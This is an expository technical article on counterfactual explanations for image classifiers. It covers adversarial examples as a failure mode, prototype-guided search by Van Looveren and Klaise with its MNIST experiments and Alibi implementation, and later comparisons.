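# Prototype-based and deep-inversion counterfactual explanations for image classifiers

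## What a counterfactual image is and why it is hard to make

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "smiling" and "not smiling". A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of a picture that the classifier assigns to a different class. The original picture is the query image. The class the classifier assigns to it is the source class, and the class the changed version should receive is the target class. Comparing the two pictures gives some idea of what the classifier's decision depended on.

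A counterfactual image shows what would have to change in a photograph for a classifier to label it differently. For a face labelled "not smiling", one would expect a picture of the same person, with the same hair and background, whose mouth now turns up at the corners. The image can also suggest that the classifier relies on other features. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) made such images for a network trained on celebrity portraits and noticed that the faces tended to gain high cheekbones and red cheeks. To test this, they photographed someone with high cheekbones who was not smiling. The classifier labelled the photograph "smiling", and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. A staged photograph is weak evidence about the classifier as a whole, but the counterfactual images did suggest a hypothesis that could be tested on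 real photographs.

The more common visual explanation is the heat map, or saliency map, which colours the regions of the query image that contributed most to the decision. For this face it would probably colour the mouth and cheeks, but would not show whether the cheeks should be redder, paler, higher or lower. *Explaining in Style* (2021) makes this criticism and adds that heat maps are poorly suited to attributes such as size or colour, which have no particular location. Heat maps for different classes can also look very similar. In *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020), the maps for a photograph of a chihuahua for the classes "French bulldog" and "tennis ball" were hardly distinguishable from the map for "chihuahua".

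Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, ran a cleaner test of what counterfactual images can reveal by introducing the fault themselves. They added 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrow classifier to the output of a smile classifier. In their example face, the counterfactual image visibly changed the eyebrows for the altered classifier but not for the original. The change in the eyebrow classifier's output per unit change in the smile classifier's output rose from 0.01 with the original smile classifier to 0.97 with the altered one.

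### From pixels to a class

A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels is, to a computer, a list of 10,000 brightness values. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, describe the usual classifier as two parts in sequence: a feature extractor, which turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers called features, and a classifier head, which turns the features into the prediction. The head normally computes one score $z_k$ for each class $k$. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 and that people read as probabilities:

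$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 88% and 12%. Scores of 12 and 10 give the same result, since only the differences matter. Counterfactual methods often measure progress by the softmax value of the target class. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), for instance, stops editing a face once that value passes a set threshold.

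Every step from pixels to probability is differentiable, so one can calculate how much the target probability would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These rates of change, one per pixel, make up the gradient. A counterfactual search uses this gradient to adjust the picture while the network's weights stay fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights for fixed pictures.

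### The basic objective

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the search the form that most later work starts from. Their concern was legal and had little to do with images: a bank could tell a rejected applicant that an income of £45,000, instead of £30,000, would have secured the loan, and could do so without disclosing how its model works. For a query $x$, a classifier $f_w$ with fixed weights $w$ and a desired output $y'$, they look for the counterfactual $x'$ that solves

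$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The squared term is a prediction loss, which shrinks as the output approaches the desired one. The function $d$ measures the distance from the query, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction loss relative to that distance. They minimise over $x'$ by gradient descent, raise $\lambda$, and minimise again until the result is satisfactory. They repeat the search from several random starting points, and the local minima they find can serve as alternative explanations. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) still states the problem for images in nearly the same way, as $\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(f(x'),y') + D(x',x)$, where the prediction loss can be any measure of how far the output is from the target class.

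A good deal hangs on the choice of distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute change in each feature, after dividing it by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much the feature varies across the data:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

Changes to features that vary a lot anyway then add little to the distance. Minimizing a sum of absolute values (the $L_1$ distance) also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes for short explanations. To show the effect of another distance, Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 or 1. With plain squared distance, the search returned students whose race was 0.3, 0.9 or −0.4. These imaginary students were close to the real ones and had the desired predicted grade, but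 they could not exist. Forcing the race variable to be 0 or 1 fixed this. Nobody knows how to write the corresponding rule for the 10,000 brightness values of a photograph.

### Why the nearest solution is usually useless

Optimizing the objective directly over pixels tends to produce an adversarial example, an image with imperceptible or meaningless changes that alter the classifier's prediction. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, describe this as the standard failure of gradient-based search on images. It occurs even with a linear classifier.

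Suppose the classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and labels a face "smiling" if the sum is positive. If we brighten every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darken every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount, each pixel adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, and all 10,000 together add 1. A face that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5 and counts as smiling, although no pixel has changed by more than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

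The table compares this change with random noise of the same strength and with a change confined to a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, roughly the size of a mouth.

| Change to the image | Pixels changed | Shift per pixel | Effect on the score | Sum of absolute shifts | Sum of squared shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels, each in the direction of its weight | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All pixels, each in a random direction | 10,000 | 0.01 | typically about 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
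| One patch, each pixel in the direction of its weight | 400 | 0.25 | 1 | 100 | 25 |

Random noise barely changes the score because its contributions cancel, so a classifier can work well on slightly grainy photographs and still be fragile. Under squared distance, the scattered change is a twenty-fifth as large as the mouth-sized change, and it is the smallest change that moves the score by 1. The sum of absolute shifts is the same for both, so the $L_1$ distance does not favor the mouth either. If the weights were unequal, minimizing the $L_1$ distance would change only the few pixels with the largest weights, which might be isolated dots.

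The argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If each of $n$ pixels shifts by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, and the weights have average size $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. This total grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel shifts by more than $\epsilon$. They used this to develop the fast gradient sign method, which in one step moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. On GoogLeNet, a large photograph classifier, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 changed the label of their example image, and that is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 raised the error from 1.6% to 99%. A shift of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits, and the added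 pattern does not look like anything that distinguishes a 3 from a 7.

It is less certain how far the linear account applies to deep networks. Its central assumption is that a query image and its adversarial version lie in a region where the network behaves linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they did not, and that the network was more non-linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The arithmetic above is therefore best read as showing that a large number of pixels is enough for the problem to arise, not as a full account of what happens inside a modern network.

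In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network on handwritten digits and looked for a change that would make it classify a particular 9 as a 7. The method of Wachter and colleagues returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9, yet the network gave it a very high probability of being a 7.

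Wachter and colleagues had already called the adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name" and observed that a counterfactual has to come from a world that is possible as well as close. They concluded that more research was needed before anyone could rely on such explanations for images. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) later formalized the distinction between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. Under its definitions, both lie within a set distance of the query and receive the target class. They differ only in their probability under the distribution of real images, which is high for a counterfactual and low for an adversarial example.

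### The data manifold and latent space

Almost all arrays of 10,000 brightness values look like static. Those that look like a face, or anything else recognizable, occupy a tiny part of the space of possible arrays. Researchers call this part the data manifold, a term that suggests a thin curved surface. A photograph of a face can change in a limited number of ways and stay on that surface, such as by turning the head, opening the mouth or dimming the light, while thousands of other changes would move it off.

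The usual tool for staying near the manifold is the autoencoder, a pair of networks. An encoder $E$ compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its code, and a decoder $D$ turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both so that $D(E(x))$ resembles $x$ for images in the training set. The space of all codes is called the latent space, a term also used for the features inside a classifier. A decoder trained only on faces tends to produce a face from any code near a face's code, so a small step in latent space can change an expression where a small step in pixel space adds speckle. Cohen and colleagues take such steps by encoding the query as $z$, subtracting a multiple of the classifier's gradient with respect to $z$, and decoding the result. They increase the multiple step by step until the classifier's output has fallen by 0.6 or begins to rise again.

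### Five ways to judge a counterfactual

*Validity* means that the classifier assigns the counterfactual to the target class. The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of attempts that succeed. *Proximity* is how little the counterfactual differs from the query under a stated distance, and *sparsity* is how few pixels or features the change touches. The scattered change in the table above scores well on proximity and as badly as possible on sparsity. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give an example where the two conflict. If a portrait is on the border between "smiling" and "serious", faint changes to a mixture of unrelated pixels will flip the classification, but a definite change to the mouth alone is more informative to a person, even though it is larger.

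*Realism* is how closely the counterfactual resembles real images, particularly those of the target class. *Faithfulness* is whether the visible change reflects what the classifier uses. Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual realistic if it looks like a draw from the true distribution of the target class, and faithful if it looks like a draw from the distribution the classifier has learned for that class. If the classifier has learned a poor model of the digit 7, its faithful counterfactuals for that class will not look much like real 7s.

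The original papers use the word "fidelity" in different senses. Vaeth and colleagues use it for realism, and Bender and colleagues use it for something close to faithfulness. Altmeyer and colleagues use it for agreement with the classifier's output. Every valid counterfactual has this agreement by construction, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

Realism can conflict with sparsity. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) shows a handwritten 5 that the classifier labels a 3 after a few pixels are changed, though it still looks like a 5 to a person. The paper compares this to a house whose value, as estimated by a model, rises above £500,000 when the owner adds bedrooms and changes nothing else. Changing one feature keeps the explanation short, but the house still has the floor area of a cheaper one, so it doesn't resemble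 houses that actually sell for more than £500,000. Making either counterfactual realistic would require more changes.

The conflict between realism and faithfulness is harder to spot, because the misleading picture may be the better-looking one. Bender and colleagues added a mark like a copyright tag to the corner of portraits, so that it tended to occur with smiling, and trained a smile classifier on them. A polished picture of the same person with a straight face would look like an excellent counterfactual but would conceal that the classifier had learned to use the tag. One of the methods they tested, DiME, edits images using a separately trained image generator. It changed the classifier's label in 88.5% of cases, but only 12.4% of those changes also worked on a second network trained to imitate the first. When a simulated user relied on DiME's images to correct the training data, the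 classifier's errors fell by 3%, against 69.6% with the method that Bender and colleagues propose. Their method also uses an imitation network in its search, so the imitation test probably favours it, and the comparison of corrected errors is more persuasive.

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) makes counterfactual medical images without consulting a classifier, to keep a classifier's biases out of them. It learns what separates two sets of images, such as healthy brain scans and scans with tumours, and exchanges only that part. A classifier trained on the same kind of scans gave about 91% of the exchanged images the intended class, so most of them are valid. But the images show how the two groups of scans differ, so they would not reveal that a particular classifier had learned to recognise tumours from a scanner artefact.

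Realism does not fully protect against adversarial examples. Classifiers also behave erratically at some points on the data manifold, and both Bender and colleagues and *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) warn that a search confined to realistic images can end at one of them. Vaeth and colleagues therefore distinguish the two kinds of image a little too sharply.

### Where the missing information comes from

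The basic objective includes no information about what real images look like, so a method that works on images has to get that information elsewhere. Most of the differences between methods come from where they get it.

Typical members of the target class are one source of guidance for the search. Van Looveren and Klaise add a term to the objective that pulls the image towards a prototype, which is an average of real members of the class, or usually of their encodings. When the target is a 3, this makes the search less likely to stop at a 5 with speckles that the classifier labels as a 3. The prototype takes little computation, but it carries information about the class and not about how the classifier tells that class from others.

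The classifier itself is another source of information about what real images look like. Its features, gradients and confidence all contain traces of its training images, and model inversion tries to recover them by optimising an image until its features or output match chosen values. This helps faithfulness because the explanation uses nothing from outside the classifier, but the image may not look realistic. One method that Altmeyer and colleagues applied to their image of a 9 relied only on the network's own confidence. That network had not been trained to estimate its own uncertainty, and the result looked like an adversarial example.

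The third source, and currently the most popular, is a separately trained image generator. On the same 9, a method that searched the latent space of such a generator produced by far the most believable 7. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that the picture then depends on two models, and that nobody can tell by looking at it which model a given stroke came from. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) likewise objects that generator-based explanations often fail to match the classifier's actual decision logic. According to *Explaining in Style*, a generator trained on retinal photographs without reference to the classifier may also never learn to draw the small signs of disease that the diagnosis depends on, in which case no search through its images will find them.

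Many methods draw on more than one source. Van Looveren and Klaise make their prototypes by averaging codes from an encoder trained separately on images, so even these prototypes depend on a second model.

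## Searching towards a class prototype: Van Looveren and Klaise's method

Van Looveren and Klaise's method changes the pixels of the query image step by step, much as Wachter and colleagues' method does, and keeps the smallest change it finds that makes the classifier give another label. Only the prototype term in its objective is new, and most of the rest comes from research on how to fool classifiers.

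### The inherited objective

Write $x_0$ for the query image, $\delta$ for the change and $x_0+\delta$ for the counterfactual. The simplest objective in the paper is

$$c\cdot L_{\text{pred}} + \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$$

where $c$ and $\beta$ are weights. The prediction loss compares the probability of the source class $t_0$ with that of its strongest rival:

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \max\Bigl([f(x_0+\delta)]_{t_0} - \max_{i\neq t_0}[f(x_0+\delta)]_i,\; -\kappa\Bigr)$$

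Suppose the network gives a handwritten 5 a probability of 0.90 of being a 5 and 0.07 of being a 3. The loss is then 0.83. If a change to the image brings the two probabilities to 0.45 and 0.50, the difference is −0.05, and the constant $\kappa$ determines how much of that negative value counts. With $\kappa = 0$, as in the paper's experiments, the loss is zero as soon as any other class overtakes the 5. From that point the prediction loss no longer affects the search, and the distance terms can shrink the change again. The squared loss of Wachter and colleagues, by contrast, keeps pushing the output towards a chosen value. Van Looveren and Klaise's loss has no target class, so a 5 may become a 3, an 8 or whichever other digit is easiest to reach.

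The other two terms are the sum of the absolute changes and the sum of the squared changes, a combination called the elastic net. The absolute values again favour sparsity, and the squares discourage a very large change to any one pixel.

In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) had used nearly the same objective to attack classifiers. Their version compares raw scores instead of probabilities and usually aims at a chosen class. They used it to alter a photograph of an ostrich in three ways, and Inception-v3, a large image classifier, labelled the results "safe", "shoe shop" and "vacuum". An objective built to produce adversarial examples unsurprisingly also produces them when the user wants an explanation.

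A year later, Dhurandhar, Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues (2018) turned the attack, which Chen had also worked on, into an explanation in *Explanations based on the Missing*. One change was to let the search only add to the image, which for a white digit on a black background means only brightening pixels. They called the addition a pertinent negative, something whose absence the classification depends on. In one of their examples, the network would label a 3 as a 5 if it had a small horizontal line at the top. The term comes from medicine, where a doctor may diagnose flu rather than pneumonia because a patient with a cough and fever has no chills. A second search looks for the pertinent positive, a minimal part of the image that would receive the same label on its own.

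Their other change was to add an autoencoder term:

$$L_{\text{AE}} = \gamma\,\lVert x_0+\delta-\text{AE}(x_0+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\text{AE}$ is an autoencoder trained on the same kind of images as the classifier. It reproduces digits well and most other patterns badly, so the term is small near the data manifold and grows with distance from it. Van Looveren and Klaise keep this term as an option, with $\gamma = 100$, and drop the rule that the search may only add to the image.

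However, the autoencoder has learned all ten digits, so the reconstruction term is equally small for a good 5 and a good 3. This is why it did not prevent the speckled 5 that the classifier labels a 3. When Van Looveren and Klaise passed that image through the autoencoder, a clear 5 came out, which shows that the image was near the manifold but among the 5s instead of the 3s. The term also does not guide the search towards the target class. A query image is already a real digit, so its reconstruction error starts low, and the term mostly penalises moving away from the manifold.

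### The prototype term

The new term needs an encoder, which can be the first half of the same autoencoder, and a representative sample of training images. The sample needs no labels, because the classifier supplies them. For each class $i$, the method encodes the images that the classifier assigned to that class, ranks them by how close their codes are to the code of the query, and averages the nearest $K$:

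$$\text{proto}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{ENC}(x_k^i)$$

It then picks the class $j$, other than the source class, whose prototype is nearest to the code of the query, and adds the squared distance to that prototype to the objective:

$$L_{\text{proto}} = \theta\,\lVert\text{ENC}(x_0+\delta)-\text{proto}_j\rVert_2^2$$

The full objective is therefore

$$c\cdot L_{\text{pred}} + \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + L_{\text{AE}} + L_{\text{proto}}$$

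The prototype depends on the query. The main experiment uses $K = 5$, so a slanted 5 drawn with a thick pen gets a prototype that averages the codes of the five 3s closest to it in code space. Those 3s will probably be slanted and thick too. Van Looveren and Klaise justify using the mean by noting that it minimizes the total squared distance to the $K$ codes.

Averaging codes should give a cleaner result than averaging pixels, which tends to produce a blur. The improvement depends on the encoder, and Van Looveren and Klaise's encoder compresses only mildly, turning the 784 pixels of a digit into a 14 by 14 grid of numbers. Its codes are therefore probably closer to coarse pictures than to lists of traits such as slant or the number of loops.

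Where no encoder is available, the method can use k-d trees. A k-d tree is an index that divides a set of points along one coordinate at a time, so that a computer can find the neighbours of a point without measuring its distance to every other one. The method builds one tree per class, looks up the $k$-th nearest image to the query in each tree except that of the source class, and takes the closest of these images as the prototype. The prototype is then a single real image, and the pull acts directly on the pixels:

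$$L_{\text{proto}} = \theta\,\lVert x_0+\delta-\text{proto}_j\rVert_2^2$$

Van Looveren and Klaise used this variant only for tables of numbers. Differences in pixel values measure the similarity of photographs poorly, because shifting a face slightly to one side changes a large share of those values.

### Keeping the smallest flip

The search uses the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (FISTA). Each iteration begins with a gradient step on every term except the sum of absolute changes, which is handled by a shrinkage rule. The rule resets any pixel that differs from its original value by $\beta$ or less, and moves every other pixel $\beta$ back toward its original value. Momentum then carries the image a little further in the direction of its latest movement, which speeds up convergence.

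The classifier labels the image after every step. The search keeps the image with the smallest $\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$ among those labelled as something other than the source class. That image need not have the lowest value of the full objective, and a toy example shows how much the two can differ.

Suppose the encoder returns every image unchanged, and ignore the prediction loss, the autoencoder term and the sum of absolute changes. Let $p$ be the difference between the prototype and the query, and $d$ the change. What remains is

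$$|d|^2 + \theta\,|d-p|^2$$

Setting the derivative $2d + 2\theta(d-p)$ to zero gives

$$d = \frac{\theta}{1+\theta}\,p$$

With $\theta = 1$, the image that minimizes the objective lies halfway between the query and the prototype. With $\theta = 10$, the value used in the k-d tree example on Seldon's *CFProto* documentation page, it is 91% of the way to the prototype, and with $\theta = 100$ it is 99% of the way.

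Now suppose the classifier changes its label at the halfway point. Starting from the query, gradient descent with $\theta = 10$ and a step size of 0.01 follows the rule

$$d_{n+1} = 0.78\,d_n + 0.2\,p$$

The first four steps take the image 20%, 36%, 48% and 57% of the way to the prototype, and later steps gradually approach 91%. The search keeps the fourth image because it is the first with a new label and every later image lies further from the query. Its squared distance from the query is $0.33\,|p|^2$, compared with $0.83\,|p|^2$ at the minimum. With a large $\theta$, then, the rule for choosing among the steps keeps the counterfactual from becoming a copy of the prototype.

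The shrinkage rule, which the toy example left out, keeps the image even closer to the query. In Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cfproto*, the rule moves pixels back by the full $\beta$ at each step, while the step size scales down the gradient. With brightness values from −0.5 to 0.5 and $\beta = 0.1$, a pixel that is 0.4 brighter in the prototype than in the query rises by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 in the first gradient step. Because this is less than 0.1, the rule resets the pixel, and the same happens at every later step. Under these settings, the prototype alone can change only pixels that differ from it by more than half the brightness range. The code also reduces the step size as the search goes on, so the shrinkage gradually outweighs the gradient. This probably explains why, in Seldon's worked example *Counterfactuals guided by prototypes on MNIST*, the first few steps turn a 7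 towards a 9 and the later ones make the change sparser.

The code chooses the weight $c$ of the prediction loss by repeating the whole search for several values. It lowers $c$ after a search that finds a counterfactual, so that the distance terms count for more, and raises it after a search that fails. Without a prototype, most of the computing time goes into finding a suitable range for $c$. If $c$ is too small, shrinkage cancels every change, and if it is too large, the change is no longer sparse.

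### The experiment on handwritten digits

Van Looveren and Klaise tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Their classifier was a small convolutional network that labelled 98.6% of the test images correctly. They drew 50 test images of each digit and ran three searches per image with different random seeds, which gave 1,500 counterfactuals for each of six objectives.

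They also introduced two scores for what they call interpretability, which is realism under another name. Both scores use autoencoders that have learned a single digit. Write $x_{\text{cf}}$ for the counterfactual, $\text{AE}_i$ for the autoencoder of the target class and $\text{AE}_{t_0}$ for that of the source class. The first score is the ratio of their reconstruction errors:

$$\text{IM1} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{cf}}-\text{AE}_i(x_{\text{cf}})\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x_{\text{cf}}-\text{AE}_{t_0}(x_{\text{cf}})\rVert_2^2+\epsilon}$$

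The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A low IM1 means that the target-class autoencoder reproduces the image well compared with the source-class one. The second score compares the output of the target-class autoencoder with that of an autoencoder trained on all ten digits:

$$\text{IM2} = \frac{\lVert \text{AE}_i(x_{\text{cf}})-\text{AE}(x_{\text{cf}})\rVert_2^2}{\lVert x_{\text{cf}}\rVert_1+\epsilon}$$

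A low IM2 means that the two autoencoders' outputs are alike. For the speckled 5 that the classifier labels a 3, the general autoencoder returns a 5 but the autoencoder for 3s does not. This image has an IM1 of 1.81 and an IM2 of 0.15. A second counterfactual, a 5 that the prototype term turned into a recognisable 6, has an IM1 of 1.04 and an IM2 of 0.12. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) later found weaknesses in both scores in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*.

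All six objectives include the elastic-net distance. The table gives their other terms and the mean results.

| Objective | Terms besides distance | Time (s) | Gradient steps | IM1 | IM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Prediction | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 | 0.165 |
| B | Prediction, autoencoder | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 | 0.160 |
| C | Prediction, prototype | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 | 0.109 |
| D | Prediction, autoencoder, prototype | 2.31 | 497 | 1.21 | 0.126 |
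| E | Prototype | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 | 0.110 |
| F | Autoencoder, prototype | 4.01 | 1,116 | 1.19 | 0.127 |

Adding the prototype to the plain objective (C against A) cut the search time by 77%, IM1 by 26% and IM2 by 34%. Adding the autoencoder term (B against A) cut IM1 by 13% and hardly changed IM2. It also cut the search time by 36% on average, though this varied greatly between searches. The example images are consistent with these scores. Starting from a 2, objectives A and B produce an image that still looks like a 2, while the four objectives with a prototype produce a clear 0.

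Even so, the mean IM1 is above 1 for every objective, which means that, on average, the source digit's autoencoder still reconstructs the counterfactual slightly better than the target digit's. By this measure, the prototype moves the images much closer to the target class, but they remain slightly closer to the source class, perhaps because the search keeps the smallest change that flips the prediction.

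Among the objectives that use a prototype, those with the autoencoder term score worse than those without it (D worse than C, and F worse than E). Some or all of the difference could come from a weaker pull towards the prototype, because Van Looveren and Klaise set $\theta$ to 200 in the objectives without the autoencoder term and to 100 in those with it.

The counterfactuals became more realistic but somewhat less sparse. The plain objective made the smallest changes, as expected, since it weighs distance only against the label. The prototype objectives C and E still changed the images less than the autoencoder term did, although this advantage shrinks as $K$ grows.

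Van Looveren and Klaise tried four values of $K$ with objective D: 2, 5, 20 and every image in the class. Realism scores improved at first as $K$ increased. With a very small $K$, the prototype is an average of only the images most like the query, which tend to lie near the boundary between the two classes. A larger $K$ brings in more typical members. The scores worsened when the average included every image in the class, which they attribute to some of those images lying close to other, unrelated classes.

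IM1 and IM2 are computed for one image at a time. To compare whole sets of counterfactuals with real digits, Van Looveren and Klaise used tests from *Kernel Stein Tests for Multiple Model Comparison* (Lim, Yamada and colleagues, 2019). Given several sources of artificial data, these tests first identify the source whose samples lie closest to the real data, then check whether each of the others is significantly further away. Van Looveren and Klaise measured distance with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is large when points resemble others in their own set more than they resemble points in the other set.

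Van Looveren and Klaise treated each objective as a source of counterfactuals and ran the tests 100 times for each target digit. For digits with more than 200 counterfactuals per objective, the tests mostly rejected A and B, the two objectives without a prototype. Only five of the ten digits had that many. Objective B, for example, produced just eight counterfactuals that the classifier labelled a 1. However, the tests compared images by their features in the classifier's own last hidden layer. An image that flips the label must already have shifted those features towards the target class, which should have helped A and B, so their rejection is fairly convincing.

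Van Looveren and Klaise also ran the tests on all ten digits pooled together, and objective A then did well. Its counterfactuals look like the real digits they started from, and a pooled comparison doesn't penalize a picture of a 5 for being labeled 3. A realism test that ignores the target class can therefore give adversarial examples a good score.

### Leaving the prediction loss out

Objective E has the best IM1 in the table and no prediction loss term. It changes the label only because an image that moves far enough towards real members of another class usually ends up in that class. The classifier labels the sample at the start and the image after each step, but does not influence the direction of the search.

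This is a great advantage with a black box, a classifier that returns probabilities but does not reveal its weights. The gradient of the prediction loss is then available only by trial. For each pixel, one has to make the image slightly brighter at that point, then slightly darker, and compare the two predictions:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k} \approx \frac{f(x+\epsilon_k)-f(x-\epsilon_k)}{2\epsilon}$$

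Here $\epsilon_k$ is an image with the value $\epsilon$ at pixel $k$ and zero elsewhere. For a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, each gradient step takes 2 × 784 = 1,568 predictions. Without the prediction loss, one prediction per step is enough. On Van Looveren and Klaise's laptop, 100 steps took 54.64 seconds with the plain objective and trial gradients, compared with 0.53 seconds with objective E and 0.72 seconds with objective F.

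In its worked example, Seldon turned one digit into a 6 with and without the prediction loss. The search took 966 seconds with the loss and 7 seconds without it. The search with the loss ran for twice as many steps because it tried two values of $c$, but each step still took more than 60 times as long.

A drawback of objective E is that the explanation depends less on the classifier. If two classifiers give the same labels to the query and every image in the sample, objective E produces the same prototype and the same sequence of images for both, and only the point at which the label changes can differ. One classifier might recognise a 3 by its open left side and the other by a quirk in how the digits were scanned, yet their counterfactuals could be almost identical.

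The labels on the sample do carry some information about the classifier. Suppose it has learned to call any digit with a bright dot in the corner a 3. Images with such dots then count as 3s in the sample and can enter the prototype, so the search may draw a dot. Whether it does would depend on how common the dots are among the nearest images. The experiments in the paper measure speed, sparsity and realism, not faithfulness.

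Restoring the prediction loss may not help much when the pull towards the prototype is this strong. For the kernel tests, Van Looveren and Klaise counted how many counterfactuals ended in each class. The table shows these counts for selected digits under objectives C and E, which differ only in the prediction loss, and under objective A, which has no prototype.

| Objective | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 9 | All ten digits |
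|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: prediction | 737 | 884 | 610 | 1,398 | 695 | 5,375 |
| C: prediction, prototype | 231 | 788 | 663 | 606 | 1,017 | 5,206 |
| E: prototype | 231 | 788 | 664 | 609 | 1,018 | 5,232 |

The searches started from the same query images, apart from some that did not finish for lack of computing time. With a prototype, the images ended in almost exactly the same classes with or without the classifier's gradient. The images may still differ in detail, and the mean IM1 is slightly higher with the prediction loss.

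### What the method needs and what the software allows

The prototype term requires a representative sample of the training data, which an outsider examining a company's classifier may not have. For images, it also requires a trained encoder in practice. An encoder is a much smaller requirement than a modern image generator, and the one used for the digits needed only four passes through the training data.

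The only images in Van Looveren and Klaise's own experiments are the MNIST digits. These are small, centred and on a plain background, so the average of a few codes is likely to resemble a digit. It is much less clear that the average of five encoded photographs of smiling people would correspond to a face. Van Looveren and Klaise also tested the k-d tree variant on a table of 30 measurements of cell nuclei from breast tumours, where it cut the search time from 2.68 to 0.35 seconds and IM1 from 2.07 to 0.94.

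In the experiments, the user could not choose the target class. The method searched towards the nearest prototype and accepted any label other than the source class, so a user who wanted to know why an image was a 9 and not a 7 might get a 4, which would not answer the question. With objective B, which has the autoencoder term but no prototype term, more than half of the counterfactuals were 8s.

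The software removes this restriction by letting users list the classes they will accept. In the worked example, a 9 becomes a 4 by default and a 7 on request. Users can also set a minimum trust score, which is the counterfactual's distance from the source-class prototype divided by its distance from the prototype of its new class. The search then rejects images that remain too close to the source class. This check is off by default. The method is part of Alibi, an open-source Python library of algorithms for explaining classification and regression models, described in *Alibi Explain* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2021).

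Seldon's software also differs from the paper in two other details. If the user does not specify $K$, the prototype is the average of every image in the class, the setting that worsened realism in the test of objective D. If the user specifies $K$, the software chooses the class whose $K$ nearest codes have the smallest average distance from the query, whereas the paper uses the distance from the query to the average of those codes. The two measures can disagree. If two codes lie on opposite sides of the query, each at a distance of 1, their average distance is 1, but their average coincides with the query, so its distance is 0.

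Choosing the target class also affects only part of the objective. The code restricts the choice of prototype to the requested classes and discards any counterfactual outside them, but the prediction loss still only pushes the image away from its source class. If a user asks for a 7 and the image turns from a 9 into a 4, the prediction loss drops to zero, and only the prototype term can move the image towards a 7. If no 7 appears, the code increases $c$ and tries again, which pushes the image harder towards the most probable class other than 9, which may well be 4.

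## How prototype guidance and its metrics fared in later tests

Van Looveren and Klaise mainly compared their prototype search with versions of it that lacked one or more terms. Other researchers have since used the search as a baseline for their own methods, and it has generally done worse than the original results suggest. Some did not tune its settings, which may explain part of the gap.

### Searching among codes instead of pixels

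The prototype search changes pixels and uses the autoencoder only to calculate extra terms. Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Latent-CF*, moved the whole search into the autoencoder's latent space. Their method encodes the query as $z = E(x_0)$ and then adjusts $z$ by gradient descent on

$$\mathcal{L}\bigl(p,\, f(D(z))\bigr)$$

where $D$ is the decoder, $f$ gives the probability of the target class and $p$ is the probability the user wants. The search stops when the two probabilities nearly agree, and the decoded image is the counterfactual. The objective has no distance term and no prototype. The result stays near the query only because the search starts there and stops early.

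They tested this on a classifier that tells handwritten 4s from 9s, with $p = 0.5$.

| Method | Typicality of pixel values | Pixels changed | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on pixels | 0.105 | 96.9% | 0.32 |
| The same, with the MAD distance | 0.131 | 46.5% | 0.41 |
| Prototype search | 0.129 | 15.5% | 7.30 |
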